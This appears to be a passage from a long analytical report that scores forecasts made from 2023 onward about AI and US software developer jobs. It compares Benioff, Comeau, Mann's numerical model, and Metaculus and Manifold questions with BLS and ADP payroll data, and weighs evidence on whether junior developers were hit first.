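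Benioff's explanation for Salesforce's flat engineering headcount is less certain than the headcount itself. He told investors in May 2026 that the company had had about 15,000 engineers for around two years (Salesforce, 2026), so growth must have stopped in about the spring of 2024. Cloud Wars reported that Agentforce went into production only in late October 2024, and quoted Benioff as saying that the company had doubled its engineering staff over the previous five years. In January 2023 Salesforce had cut about 7,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and Benioff had told employees that "we hired too many people" in the pandemic. After that, Salesforce might well have stopped adding engineers in 2024 even without AI. The 30% gain he claimed is plausible, since trials of coding assistants at other companies found about 26%, but an employer could use a gain of that size either to hire fewer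 people or to build more software.

In August 2025, Benioff said Salesforce had reduced its customer support staff from 9,000 to 5,000 (Fortune, 2026), so he was right about support as well. By May 2026, he told investors, Agentforce was handling twice as many enquiries on the company's help site as its human agents. Salesforce kept its 15,000 people in engineering, even though its finance chief, Robin Washington, said on the same call that AI coding tools had helped them ship twice as many features and twice as much code as a year earlier. The most likely reason for the difference is that customers ask a limited number of questions, whereas a software company seldom runs out of features to build.

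The freeze has held since, though in 2026 Salesforce began recruiting 1,000 graduates and interns to work on Agentforce. In May, Burleigh (2026) reported in *As AI slashes white-collar jobs* that the company was still not adding engineers and was expanding mainly in sales. In August, Salesforce announced 133 job cuts, its third round of the year. Stan (2026) found in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* that the cuts in Washington state fell heavily on engineers and that the company had not mentioned AI in its official notices.

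Benioff controlled the outcome he forecast, so getting it right took little foresight. Still, his forecast fits the US data much better than Mostaque's. US developer jobs rose slightly, roughly as they would if employers across the country replaced the people who left and added few others.

### Comeau and the case for the jobs

Comeau wrote *The End of Front-End Development* (2023) in the week after OpenAI showed GPT-4 turning a hand-drawn sketch into a working website. Front-end developers build the part of a website or app that people see and use, so the demonstration seemed directly relevant to their jobs. Beginners were telling him they feared the jobs would be gone before they had learned the trade.

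He thought AI would make skilled developers more productive without replacing them, and that large technology companies were "a very long way" from swapping developers for people who write prompts. He also thought the number of developer jobs might rise, but called this "wild speculation". He set no deadline, but hoped readers would not look back in five years, with developers in greater demand, and regret giving up. A fair test is therefore whether the US has at least as many developers in March 2028 as it had in March 2023.

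He is on pace by that test because of the same 1% rise that puts Mostaque off pace. His suggestion that there might be more jobs cannot be scored, because a forecast that something "could" happen is correct whether or not it happens.

He deserves only modest credit for this forecast. The occupation had been growing for two decades, so someone who had never heard of ChatGPT could have predicted in 2023 that developers would still have jobs in 2028, though they would probably have expected more growth than there has been. Sceptics' records look better partly because it is safer to forecast that something will continue than that it will end.

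The forecasts Comeau was arguing against are hard to score. In *The Post-Developer Era* (2025), where he reviewed his own forecast two years after making it, he recalled that the common view on Twitter was that AI would end demand for front-end developers in a few months, or "a year or two at most". This is an opponent's summary that names no one who held the view, so it doesn't meet the requirement that readers can trace a forecast to its source. Anyone who did make that forecast was wrong by March 2025.

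Comeau gave two reasons for expecting the jobs to last. One was that people want far more software than developers have time to build, so faster developers would build more. In his example, a company needs four developers, who would cost $600,000 a year at $150,000 each, so it pays an agency $500,000 instead. If AI doubled developers' productivity, the company could do the work by hiring two developers for $300,000, the first it had ever employed.

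Comeau's example doesn't show what he wanted it to. The company gains two developers, but the agency loses a contract that kept up to four people busy, so fewer developers do the same work. The agency could also use AI and lower its price. For total employment to rise after productivity doubles, customers must order more than twice as much software. Comeau believed they would, because every company he had worked for had more plans than developers, but his example assumes that the amount of work stays the same.

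### Right about jobs, wrong about the tools

His other reason was that AI could not do the job. Language models, he wrote, could not check their assumptions or test whether their answers were true, so they would always make some mistakes. He thought those mistakes would be disastrous in a large program. His own blog had about 65,000 lines of code in more than 900 files, and he thought even 95% accuracy would make a program that size extremely hard to repair. He compared this to a developer working for months on a project without ever running it. He also doubted that models could learn to build large programs, because few large ones are public and every one is different.

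At 95% accuracy, a 65,000-line program would contain about 3,250 wrong lines, so his worry was reasonable for a chatbot that writes all of its code in one go. Coding agents instead run the program as they work and catch many mistakes before they pile up. A language model still can't run anything on its own, but developers of AI tools gave it a way to do so, which removed the obstacle on which most of his argument depended. By his own account this happened quickly, and in the 2025 review he described using an agent that noticed and often fixed certain kinds of errors in its own code.

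The review contains a second wrong forecast about capability. In April 2025 Comeau thought that AI progress was becoming "more incremental" and that nothing truly game-changing had come out for a while. He cited a team that had tried Devin, an AI system sold as a software engineer, and found it completed 3 of 20 tasks. He still wrote most of his code by hand. Over the next year AI's share of new code at Google rose from around 30% to 75%, and coding agents, previously a curiosity, became an everyday tool for many programmers.

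Some of his technical points have held up better. He warned that people who can't program wouldn't notice faults such as security holes or a pop-up that blind users can't operate. Google still had engineers approve AI-written code in April 2026. He also correctly expected that people without training would very soon be able to make small, self-contained projects with a chatbot.

Some sceptics about job losses underestimated the tools, but Thomas Dohmke of GitHub expected AI to write 80% of code and still expected developers to keep their jobs. Both forecasts look reasonable in 2026. He also had a commercial motive for the second, because GitHub sells Copilot by the seat and would sell fewer seats if its customers employed fewer developers.

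Mostaque predicted AI's abilities more accurately than Comeau did. His July 2023 claim that AI could test code and come up with ideas "just better" than people was an exaggeration at the time, but three years later it was accurate for some of that work. Both men assumed that the number of programmers depends on whether AI can write code, so Mostaque expected programmers to disappear because it could, while Comeau expected them to remain partly because it couldn't. But at Salesforce, code output doubled in a year and the number of engineers did not change.

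Comeau's argument about demand did not depend on AI being weak, so the failure of his other argument does not undermine it. He repeated it in the 2025 review, writing that a "developer renaissance" within a year or two would not surprise him, once companies accepted that they still needed people. Demand has recovered somewhat. Burleigh cites a Citadel Securities analysis that found 11% more advertisements for software engineers on Indeed in 2026 than a year before, though still well below the pre-pandemic level. This is not yet a renaissance, but the two years he allowed run until the spring of 2027.

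The official counts that put Comeau's forecast on pace end in May 2025, a month after that review. They are good evidence that assistants such as Copilot and the early ChatGPT did not eliminate the occupation, but much weaker evidence about the effect of agents.

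## Numerical forecasts of developer employment from 2023

Jonathan Mann, a cybersecurity architect who also forecasts for a group called Samotsvety, specified the official survey, the occupations and the years for his forecast, whereas Josh Comeau and Emad Mostaque did not say how to count programmers. In June 2023 he forecast that US employment in "Computer and Mathematical Occupations", the BLS group that includes developers, would grow 5.5% between 2023 and 2025. Employment grew 1.6%. He was right that AI would not cause large job losses in those years, but a forecast of no growth would have been closer.

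Mann published the whole calculation, so readers can check each number in it. In 2023, users of the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold also made numerical forecasts of developers' jobs and pay, though most of the questions had only a handful of respondents.

### How Mann reached 5.5%

Mann's *AI Isn't Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet* (2023), an article in the magazine Asterisk, starts by estimating employment growth without AI. Employment in the group had grown by an average of 2.6% a year over two decades, which is about 5% every two years. Mann lowered the two-year figure to 4% because of higher interest rates, recent layoffs at technology companies and an uncertain economy.

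He then estimated how much more productive AI would make developers. GitHub's experiment with freelancers had found them "55% faster" with AI, and he thought a typical developer spent about 45% of the time coding, so he multiplied the two and got a 25% gain. Four developers could then do the work of five, and each piece of code would cost 20% less.

A gain of that size can add jobs at one company and remove them at another. In Mann's first example, a company with three programmers, each paid $100,000 a year, wants a recommendation engine that would raise annual profits by $150,000. Without AI, it would need two more programmers, so the project would lose $50,000 a year. With AI, it would need only one more, and the project would be profitable. His second company employs three programmers but has only enough work for two and a half. With AI, it needs only two, so one loses their job. Total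 employment at the two companies stays at six.

Across the whole group, Mann estimated three long-run effects of AI:

- **New AI industries, +10%.** Machine-learning roles already made up about a tenth of developer roles, and he expected companies built on language models to reach a similar share.
- **Cheaper software, +5%.** This depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. He used 0.25, so a 20% fall in cost raises demand by 5%.
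- **Lost jobs, −15%.** Mann took cash machines as his guide. He reckoned that they could do 60% of a bank teller's work and would end up cutting teller jobs by 45%, or 0.75% for each 1% of the work. If AI could do 20% of a developer's work, jobs would fall by 15%.

He expected only part of this to happen by 2025, so he scaled the effects down for adoption and integration. *Adoption* was the share of developers who would use language models for most of their professional programming by 2025, which he put at 55%. *Integration* was how far businesses would have adjusted their plans. He assumed this adjustment would take about four years, the average time workers in these occupations stay with an employer. Half of that time would pass by 2025, which gives 50%, but he lowered this to 35% because organisations change slowly.

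| Term | Long-run effect | Scaled by | Effect by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth without AI | | | +4% |
| New AI industries | +10% | Integration (35%) | +3.5% |
| Cheaper software | +5% | Adoption × integration (19%) | +1% |
| Lost jobs | −15% | Adoption × integration (19%) | −3% |

In the article he added the terms up, and in a footnote he multiplied them:

1.04 × 1.035 × 1.01 × 0.97 = 1.0545

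Both methods give growth of about 5.5%.

### The total against the official counts

The counts below come from the employer survey that Mann named. The 2022 and 2023 counts are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022* and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. The 2024 count is from Salary by Occupation's *Computer and Mathematical Occupations*, which republishes BLS data.

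| May of | Jobs in computer and mathematical occupations | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,003,910 | |
| 2023 | 5,177,400 | +3.5% |
| 2024 | 5,192,890 | +0.3% |
| 2025 | 5,260,110 | +1.3% |

Growth of 5.5% from 2023 would have produced about 5,462,000 jobs, 202,000 more than the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated. The Bureau gave a relative standard error of 0.2% for 2023, or about 10,000 jobs, so sampling error can't explain the gap. Mann correctly forecast growth but overestimated its size.

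Simpler forecasts did better than Mann's, which missed by 3.9 percentage points. A forecast of no growth would have missed by 1.6 points, and Mann's own estimate of growth without AI would have missed by 2.4. The BLS projection for the ten years from 2023 put growth in computer occupations at 11.7%, which implied about 2.3% by 2025 if growth were linear.

Mann's forecast was too high whether growth is measured from May 2023 or from May 2022, the date of the newest BLS figure published when he wrote. The group grew 5.1% from May 2022 to 2025, which is close to his forecast, but that is three years of growth and his forecast covered two. Extending his model to three years, with growth without AI continuing at the same pace and the effects of AI unchanged, gives about 7.5%. The forecast seems closer when measured from 2022 only because that period includes the 3.5% rise in the year to May 2023,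 most of which had already happened when he was writing.

The survey's lag could have helped or hurt him. BLS updates each employer's total number of staff to the latest six months but pools three years of answers about what those staff do. The figures therefore reflect job losses at a shrinking software company quickly, but take longer to reflect an employer of constant size replacing programmers with salespeople. The 2023 count also used two of the six survey panels in the 2025 count, from November 2022 and May 2023. If AI had been changing the mix of staff, the figures would have reflected only some of that change by May 2025.

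Mann's error of 3.8% of the group's jobs is still small next to those of the best-known forecasters. Even assuming a steady decline, Mostaque's forecast of no programmers by 2028 implied a loss of about 40% by 2025.

He expected powerful AI but thought it would take longer than two years to affect the employment figures. Mann's *AI Progress and Safety* lists a January 2024 post on what people could do once AI achieves "cognitive superiority".

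### Adoption and productivity

Mann worked out the 55% from Copilot's early users, starting with the roughly 1.2 million people who had signed up for its technical preview. He assumed that half used it for work and a quarter lived in the US, which gives 150,000 people, and he called this 3.5% of developers. That implies 4.3 million US developers, but BLS counted 1,534,790 in May 2022, which would make the share about 10%.

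He placed the 3.5% on an S-curve, the path smartphones had followed, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. On the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the odds of adoption (adopters divided by non-adopters) multiply by the same factor each year. The odds tripled between the 3.5% in mid-2022 and his estimate of 10% in mid-2023. Two more years at that pace gives 51%, close to his 55%. Starting from 10% in 2022 instead gives 76% by 2025, just above the top of his range of 35% to 75%, so the choice of denominator mattered a good deal.

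No survey measured exactly what he forecast. The closest is Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, in which 51% of professional developers said they used AI tools daily. Almost anyone who does most of their programming with AI would use it daily, so the share who met his definition was probably below 51%. His forecast of 55% looks a little high, but well within his own range.

An error in the adoption rate would barely have changed Mann's forecast. His model gives 6.3% growth with 35% adoption and 4.8% with 75%. The elasticity doesn't explain the miss either. Mann chose 0.25 "in the absence of good empirical data", from estimates for labour that ranged from 0.15 to 0.7. Across that range, the forecast varies only from 5.1% to 7.3%.

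Mann's estimate of a 25% productivity gain was almost exactly right, but by luck. Mann treated the time freelancers saved in an experiment as a gain in speed. Converted correctly, that saving means 33% more output for the whole job. But the experiment used a toy task, and trials inside companies found a gain of 26%. The misreading lowered the estimate by about as much as the artificial task had raised it.

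Integration can't be scored, because nobody measures how far businesses have adjusted their plans to AI. It also has the most influence on AI's effect in the model, since it scales all three AI terms. Mann chose a faster pace than his historical cases suggested. By his account, factory job losses did not speed up until almost a decade after companies adopted outsourcing, and the number of bank tellers peaked in 2007, about thirty years after cash machines came into wide use.

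### Growth without AI

Most of the miss must come from the 4% figure for growth without AI, the estimated effect of AI, or both. The two can't be separated using the counts, which reflect only the combined result. But any assumed rate of growth without AI implies how large AI's effect must have been for the total to come to 1.6%.

| Growth without AI, 2023 to 2025 | Basis for the assumption | Implied effect of AI |
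|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Mann was right about AI | +1.4% |
| 2.4% | The group grew as fast as all US jobs | −0.8% |
| 4% | Mann was right about growth without AI | −2.3% |
| 7.7% | AI slowed growth by 3 points a year | −5.7% |

Total US employment grew 2.4%, from about 151.8 million in 2023 to 155.5 million in May 2025, according to a calculation from BLS data. The 2023 total comes from figures for local areas, which imply that computer jobs made up 3.41% of all US jobs. By May 2025 their share had slipped to 3.38%. Computer jobs had usually grown faster than other jobs, so something was holding them back in particular. It could have been AI, but companies had also hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, and high interest rates hit technology companies hard.

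The last row uses a Federal Reserve study of coders. As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise it, coders' employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT than it would have without AI. Coders and the computer and mathematical group are similar in size but cover different occupations, so the figure is only a rough estimate for the group. If it is right for the group, Mann's forecast of growth without AI was 3.7 points too low and his estimate of AI's effect was about 7 points too high. These errors partly cancelled, so his total was only 3.9 points too high.

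However, that row assumes that employment would have grown 7.7% in two years without AI, well above the long-run trend of about 5%, while technology companies were cutting staff. An AI effect between zero and −2.3% fits the group's total better. In the first row, AI adds jobs, as Mann expected, but only if employment in computing would otherwise have stopped growing, which looks less likely.

### The jobs that AI was supposed to create

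In Mann's model, AI raises employment by 1.4% by 2025 (1.035 × 1.01 × 0.97). The effect is positive only because he scaled the terms for cheaper software and lost jobs by both adoption and integration, but the term for new AI jobs by integration alone. He reasoned that everyone at companies built on language models uses them, so adoption there is always 100%.

That is true of the companies' own staff, but the companies also need customers. A start-up that sells a coding assistant can't hire many people while few developers use one. If new jobs depend on adoption as the other two terms do, they add 1.9% instead of 3.5%, and the three AI effects cancel to about zero. The forecast for the group falls to 3.9%, which is still too high.

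The long-run numbers explain why. Ten percent from new industries plus 5% from cheaper software equals the 15% of jobs lost. When the terms are simply added, AI's net effect therefore reduces to

10% × integration × (1 − adoption)

With Mann's values this is 10% × 0.35 × 0.45, or about 1.6%, slightly more than the 1.4% from multiplying. The effect shrinks as more developers use AI and disappears when all of them do, which Mann almost certainly did not intend in a forecast that AI will create jobs. If adoption and integration are both complete, the multiplied version gives 1.10 × 1.05 × 0.85 = 0.98, or about 2% fewer jobs.

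The outcome also gets worse as AI improves. If AI doubled developers' productivity instead of raising it by a quarter, the cost of code would halve. On Mann's ratios, demand would then rise by 12.5% and lost jobs would reach 37.5%. With full adoption and integration, employment would fall by 23%. Mann limited his forecast to the AI of 2023 and wrote that by 2030 there might be a "tipping point" after which demand for developers declined. In his own equations, that point comes at a productivity gain of about 21%, less than the 25% he assumed, once every developer and business has adjusted.

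The 10% for new industries is also his weakest input. Machine-learning roles may make up a tenth of developer jobs without having increased the total by a tenth, because many of the people in them would otherwise have been ordinary developers. The 2.6% yearly trend he used for growth without AI already includes growth from earlier technologies such as machine learning, so adding a separate allowance for new industries counts some growth twice.

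He also applied a figure for developers to everyone in the group. Developers, programmers, testers and people who build websites made up 41% of the group in 2025. The rest were mostly support staff, systems analysts, network administrators and data scientists. If all three AI terms apply only to that 41%, AI's net effect in the model is 0.6%.

The group's makeup gives a partial check on the new jobs. These figures compare the May 2025 count with the Bureau of Labor Statistics count for May 2022.

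| Occupation | May 2022 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,534,790 | 1,687,890 | +153,100 |
| Data scientists | 159,630 | 262,440 | +102,810 |
| Information security analysts | 163,690 | 190,650 | +26,960 |
| Network support specialists | 168,920 | 146,190 | −22,730 |
| Everyone else in the group | 2,976,880 | 2,972,940 | −3,940 |

Developers and data scientists together gained 255,910 jobs over three years and the whole group gained 256,200, so total employment in the other occupations barely changed.

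Mann's 3.5% would have meant about 181,000 new AI jobs between 2023 and 2025. The group grew by 82,710 jobs, so he can be right about the new jobs only if nearly 100,000 others disappeared. BLS has no occupation for people who build AI products and counts most of them as developers or data scientists. Even if every data scientist added since 2022 worked on language models, which is very unlikely, they would make up 57% of the 181,000, and that includes three years of growth instead of two.

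### Metaculus on pay and numbers

Metaculus is a website that combines people's estimates of probabilities and quantities into community forecasts. The forecast below has a clear date and measure, and is about pay. Metaculus' *What will be the median annual wage for computer and mathematical occupations* (2023) opened on 8 March, a week before OpenAI released GPT-4, and covered the US median in 2025. Eight people answered, and their median forecast was $113,900. The middle half of the community's distribution ran from $102,200 to $128,500.

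BLS put median pay for the group at $52.54 an hour in May 2025, or about $109,300 for a full year. The forecast was 4% too high but well within the middle half. Forecasters had to predict inflation as well as demand for workers. Prices rose 10% between May 2022 and May 2025 while the group's median pay rose 8.8%, so median pay fell about 1% after inflation.

A second question, Metaculus' *What will be the mean inflation adjusted annual wage of software developers* (2023), opened on 15 July and asked for developers' mean pay in a series of years up to 2040, in May 2023 dollars. By January 2025 four people had answered, and Metaculus showed a median of $139,500, with the middle half between $130,300 and $151,600. The archived page doesn't show which year this forecast was for. Developers' mean pay in May 2025 was $148,100, or about $140,100 in May 2023 dollars. If the median was for 2025, it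 was less than 1% too low. If it was for a later year, the forecasters expected inflation-adjusted pay to stay close to its May 2025 level.

Metaculus' companion question, *How many software developers will there be in the US* (2023), opened on 1 August and also runs to 2040. Its archived versions show no median, so it can't be scored.

More people answered Metaculus' *What will be the global number of full time programmers working* (2024), which opened on 29 October 2024 and asked for the number in 2030 as a percentage of the number in 2024. The median of 16 forecasters was 91.5%, a fall of 8.5% in six years, or about 1.5% a year. The middle half ran from 57% to 122%, and the forecasters gave a 10% chance that the number would grow by more than half. No agency counts the world's programmers, so the question will be hard to resolve. In the US, the combined number of developers and computer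 programmers rose 0.9% in the year to May 2025, slightly better than the median forecast.

Four, eight or sixteen people are too few for their median to represent informed opinion, and one confident newcomer can shift it. But the medians in these questions were all modest and none implied that the occupation would collapse, although a quarter of the 2024 distribution lay below 57%. Metaculus forecasters have since stayed close to that view, and the median in the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is about 7% fewer US developers by 2030.

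### The Manifold question on a 15% fall

On Manifold, users bet play money on questions, and the market price serves as a probability. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, asked on the site whether the number of US software developers would fall by more than 15% from 2023 to 2028. The description of *Will the number of people employed as software developers in the US* says that many people had recently claimed AI coding tools would soon make developers obsolete. It also says that BLS had not yet published its 2022 figure, so the question dates from before 25 April 2023.

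Barnett's question has proper resolution criteria, with BLS as the source. The 2021 figure it quotes, 1,364,180 developers, comes from the employer survey. The question resolves as "not applicable" if BLS substantially changes its definition or method, or does not publish the figures before 2030. Barnett alone decides whether a change is substantial. This is a sensible precaution because the government had reclassified the occupation only a few years earlier.

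The survey count for 2023 was about 1.66 million, estimated from that year's projections total, which is usually about 2% higher. A fall of more than 15% would therefore take the count below roughly 1.41 million, which is still more than in 2021. Developer employment grew so fast in the hiring boom that a 15% fall would undo only about two years of growth.

Manifold's *When will American software engineers start to face significant disemployment?* listed Barnett's question at 29% in January 2025. The price was 50% in April, when apparently 54 people had traded on the question, and Manifold listed it at 41% in July. These prices come from archived pages, which can lag behind the live market. The table also gives the Brier score for each price (lower is better).

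| Date | Price | Brier score if jobs fall by more than 15% | Brier score if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 29% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| April 2025 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| July 2025 | 41% | 0.35 | 0.17 |

The price closest to the end of 2024 is the fairest to score because traders had seen early coding agents by April. It would earn a very good score if the fall doesn't happen and a poor one if it does. Traders who moved to 50% gave up most of the possible gain to protect themselves against being badly wrong.

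Dario Amodei had forecast in March that AI would soon write nearly all code, and the Washington Post had reported that a quarter of programming jobs were gone. Either might have pushed the price up, although the Post's figure did not cover developers. In a market this small, a few determined bettors could also have raised the price.

Other prices on Manifold are a reason for caution. In January 2025, when traders gave a 29% chance to a fall of more than 15% by 2028, traders in another market gave a 76% chance that there would be more software engineers five years after the question was asked. If both markets covered the same years and the same people, the two outcomes would be mutually exclusive, yet their chances add up to 105%. The periods probably differ, so the prices don't strictly contradict each other, but a large market with real money at stake would be less prone to such inconsistencies.

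In May 2025, developer employment was 1% to 2% above its 2023 level, whereas a steady decline of 15% over five years would have left it about 6% below. To get below Barnett's threshold of 1.41 million by May 2028, it would have to drop by 16% in three years, or almost 6% a year. TPRI counted a record 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. The upward direction of that count is comparable with Barnett's forecast, but its level isn't, because a monthly count of an occupation can only come from the household survey, which gives much higher numbers than the employer survey.

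Traders have been far more certain about computer programmers, the smaller occupation. Manifold's *Will the bureau of labor report that there were more computer programmers* in 2030 than in 2023 stood at 2%, with apparently 81 traders.

Because the employer survey pools three years of data, a "yes" on Barnett's question is harder to reach. Suppose every employer replaced 30% of its developers with other staff at the start of 2027. Only three of the six panels behind the May 2028 count would include the change, so the published fall would be roughly 15%, which is the question's threshold. If the cuts came in 2028 instead, the question would resolve "no" in 2029 even though a large share of developers would already be out of work.

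## Forecasts that junior programmers would be hit first

Mann and the traders on Manifold treated developers as a single group. Steve Yegge (2024), a former Amazon and Google engineer, predicted in *The death of the junior developer* that AI would favour experienced people and leave beginners struggling to find work. He was right about that, as the number of US developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about a fifth since late 2022, while the number over 35 has grown. But the fall began before he wrote, and studies disagree on whether the employers that use AI are the ones hiring fewer beginners.

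### Why beginners would lose

Yegge based his forecast on an improvement in chat models. Until the spring of 2024, they often wrecked long files when asked to edit them, and many programmers thought chat was for beginners. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in mid-May, could edit a 1,000-line file and leave the rest intact. Yegge expected models to write nearly all source code "within a few years", and could imagine it happening in 12 to 18 months. Programmers would describe what they wanted and review the result.

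He thought beginners would be bad at reviewing AI suggestions. While he was working on a small design problem, GPT-4o proposed rewriting a whole subsystem. The code would have worked and the reasons were persuasive, but the design would have caused serious trouble elsewhere in the software. He was sure a less experienced developer would have accepted it. He defined "senior" as knowing what you want before the AI writes it and noticing when its advice is bad.

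He also argued that models could already do the work employers give juniors. He described a law firm questioning whether it still needed junior associates, since senior lawyers could write the prompts and check the documents themselves. Employers of programmers, he argued, would ask "Why hire a junior developer to write mediocre code" if a model can do it ten times faster.

Yegge's forecast was milder than the title of his post. He called the post speculative and said juniors "might well" be a casualty, by which he meant they would become "less marketable". He also claimed more broadly that 2024 was a bad year to be "a junior anything" in any industry.

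Yegge had a product to sell, the AI coding assistant Cody, which he was building at the software company Sourcegraph. Sourcegraph's chief executive, Quinn Slack, told the engineering site LeadDev that the end of junior developers as we know them was "coming for sure". The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in a post also called *The Death of the Junior Developer*, noted Yegge's conflict of interest but said the anecdotes matched what he had been seeing. In an October 2024 talk, *The Death of the Junior Developer, and Other Lessons Learned*, Yegge and Kim (2024) put the gain for developers who learned to use AI at five to ten times, far more than any measurement of finished work has found.

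### The case that AI helps beginners most

In 2024 there was better evidence for the opposite view, that AI would help juniors most. In a study of about 5,000 customer-support agents, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average, and by 34% among novices. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) cites this study and one on writing tasks as evidence that chatbots help people with less expertise most. The least experienced programmers also gained most in the trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third firm, though beginners in McKinsey's study were slower with AI on some tasks.

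If AI helps junior programmers more than senior ones, it seems employers should want more juniors. Suppose a junior earns $80,000 and finishes 50 tasks a year, and a senior earns $160,000 and finishes 100. Each costs the employer $1,600 per task. If AI makes the junior 30% more productive and the senior 5%, the cost per task falls to about $1,230 for the junior and $1,520 for the senior.

That calculation compares a junior who has AI with a junior who doesn't. An employer can also hire no junior and have a senior give the work to the AI directly. If the senior would spend five hours a week explaining and checking the work whether a junior or the AI did it, the junior adds nothing to that work. Doubling the junior's speed would not help, because the senior would have twice as much to check.

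Beginners in the experiments also didn't need the two abilities that Yegge thought they lacked. In GitHub's test with freelancers, for example, they knew in advance what counted as correct, so they could do well without judging the design. The results are good evidence that AI speeds up beginners on well-defined tasks, but they don't show that employers will hire more beginners.

### Payroll records by age

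The best evidence on age comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same ADP clients every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Its sample includes the ages and occupations of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the customer-support study, which is the leading evidence for the other side.

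In slides from January 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, which uses the same records, showed the same split in October 2026, with large declines for the youngest developers, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for everyone older. The number of developers aged 41 to 49 had risen by more than 20%.

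The study's headline figure covers all occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by the β exposure score from *GPTs are GPTs* and split them into five groups. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

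Employers did this mostly by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. An age group can shrink quickly without layoffs because people age out of it. If an employer has 100 developers of each age from 22 to 25, 100 of them turn 26 every year. If it hires only 80 new 22-year-olds a year and fires nobody, the group shrinks from 400 to 320 in four years, a fall of 20%.

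### Comparing workers within the same firm

A firm in trouble may cut its young staff for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared groups of workers within each firm. Suppose a firm has 100 young people in the least exposed jobs and 100 in the most exposed, and after a bad year it has 90 and 80. The method treats the 10% fall in the least exposed jobs as the firm's general trouble. What remains for the most exposed jobs is 80/90, a fall of 11%. The regression does the same for every firm and month:

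log E(y) = α(firm, group) + β(firm, month) + γ(group, month)

Here y is the number of young workers in an exposure group, α is the firm's usual staffing of that group, and β is the effect of anything that hits the whole firm in that month. The result of interest, γ, is the extra change in the group compared with the least exposed jobs. This comparison can't remove the effect of a shock that hits one occupation at many firms, such as a surplus of engineers hired during the pandemic.

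The within-firm result has weakened. In August 2025 the gap for the most exposed fifth of occupations, which includes software developers, was 11%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since added a year of data and improved how they match people to occupations. Under the same rules for which firms to include, the gap is now 5% and not statistically significant (p = 0.26). In the second most exposed fifth, it is 12% and statistically significant.

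| Comparison, workers aged 22 to 25, November 2022 to June 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths against the other three | −19% |
| Most exposed fifth against least, no controls | −18 points |
| Same, allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation | −9 points |
| Same firm, most exposed fifth, 2025 rules | −5% (not significant) |
| Same firm, most exposed fifth, looser rules | −7% |

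Controlling for education halves the gap. If jobs that need a degree suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller figure is more accurate. But if AI is good at what people learn in formal education, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2 points, and possibly zero, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, compared with 13 points in ADP's records. But the two sources nearly agree in professional services, information and finance (21 and 23 points). About half of US developers work in software publishing, computer systems design or finance, which are all in those sectors, so ADP's figures are probably more reliable for programmers than for young workers in general.

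The gap extends beyond programming, since leaving out every computer occupation barely changes the estimate. The declines are concentrated in jobs where people use Anthropic's Claude to hand over tasks rather than work through them with it, which fits Yegge's account of the work employers would stop needing juniors for. Experienced workers did better in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice, and this result holds after adjusting for education.

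Pay at the bottom of the developer range rose much faster than the median. In the payroll data, base pay also grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers after ChatGPT's release, though the difference has narrowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because firms cut back most on their lower-paid recruits.

### Do the firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

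If AI is replacing beginners, the firms that use it most should be cutting junior jobs most. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) tested this with US résumés in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. The latest version, from May 2026, covers 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter once it advertised for a "GenAI integrator", a person hired to build generative AI into the business. After adoption, junior employment fell sharply, and fewer people entered entry-level roles.

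The method's weakness is that a firm that advertises for AI integrators may already have been planning to employ fewer juniors, and the advertisement may be a sign of that plan rather than its cause. The method also misses firms whose staff use ChatGPT but that don't advertise for integrators.

Humlum and Vestergaard measured chatbot use directly in Denmark. They surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, and linked the answers to government records of jobs, hours and earnings up to December 2024. The late 2024 survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Early-career employment in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not account for the decline. Those workplaces' hiring, departures and total employment changed no differently from other workplaces', both for early-career staff and for everyone else.

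This is the strongest evidence against Yegge's explanation, but it has two limits. The records end before coding agents came into wide use. Also, about 40% of workers used chatbots even where employers didn't promote them, compared with almost twice that share where employers did. If full use of chatbots cut junior hiring by 10%, comparing workplaces with 40% and 80% use would show a difference of only 4%. Humlum and Vestergaard say their estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest changes, so a large effect of chatbots in Denmark by 2024 looks unlikely.

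The American and Danish results can both be correct, because encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a much smaller step than hiring people to rebuild the firm's work around AI. It is also possible that the American adopters would have hired fewer juniors even without AI.

### Vacancies and graduates

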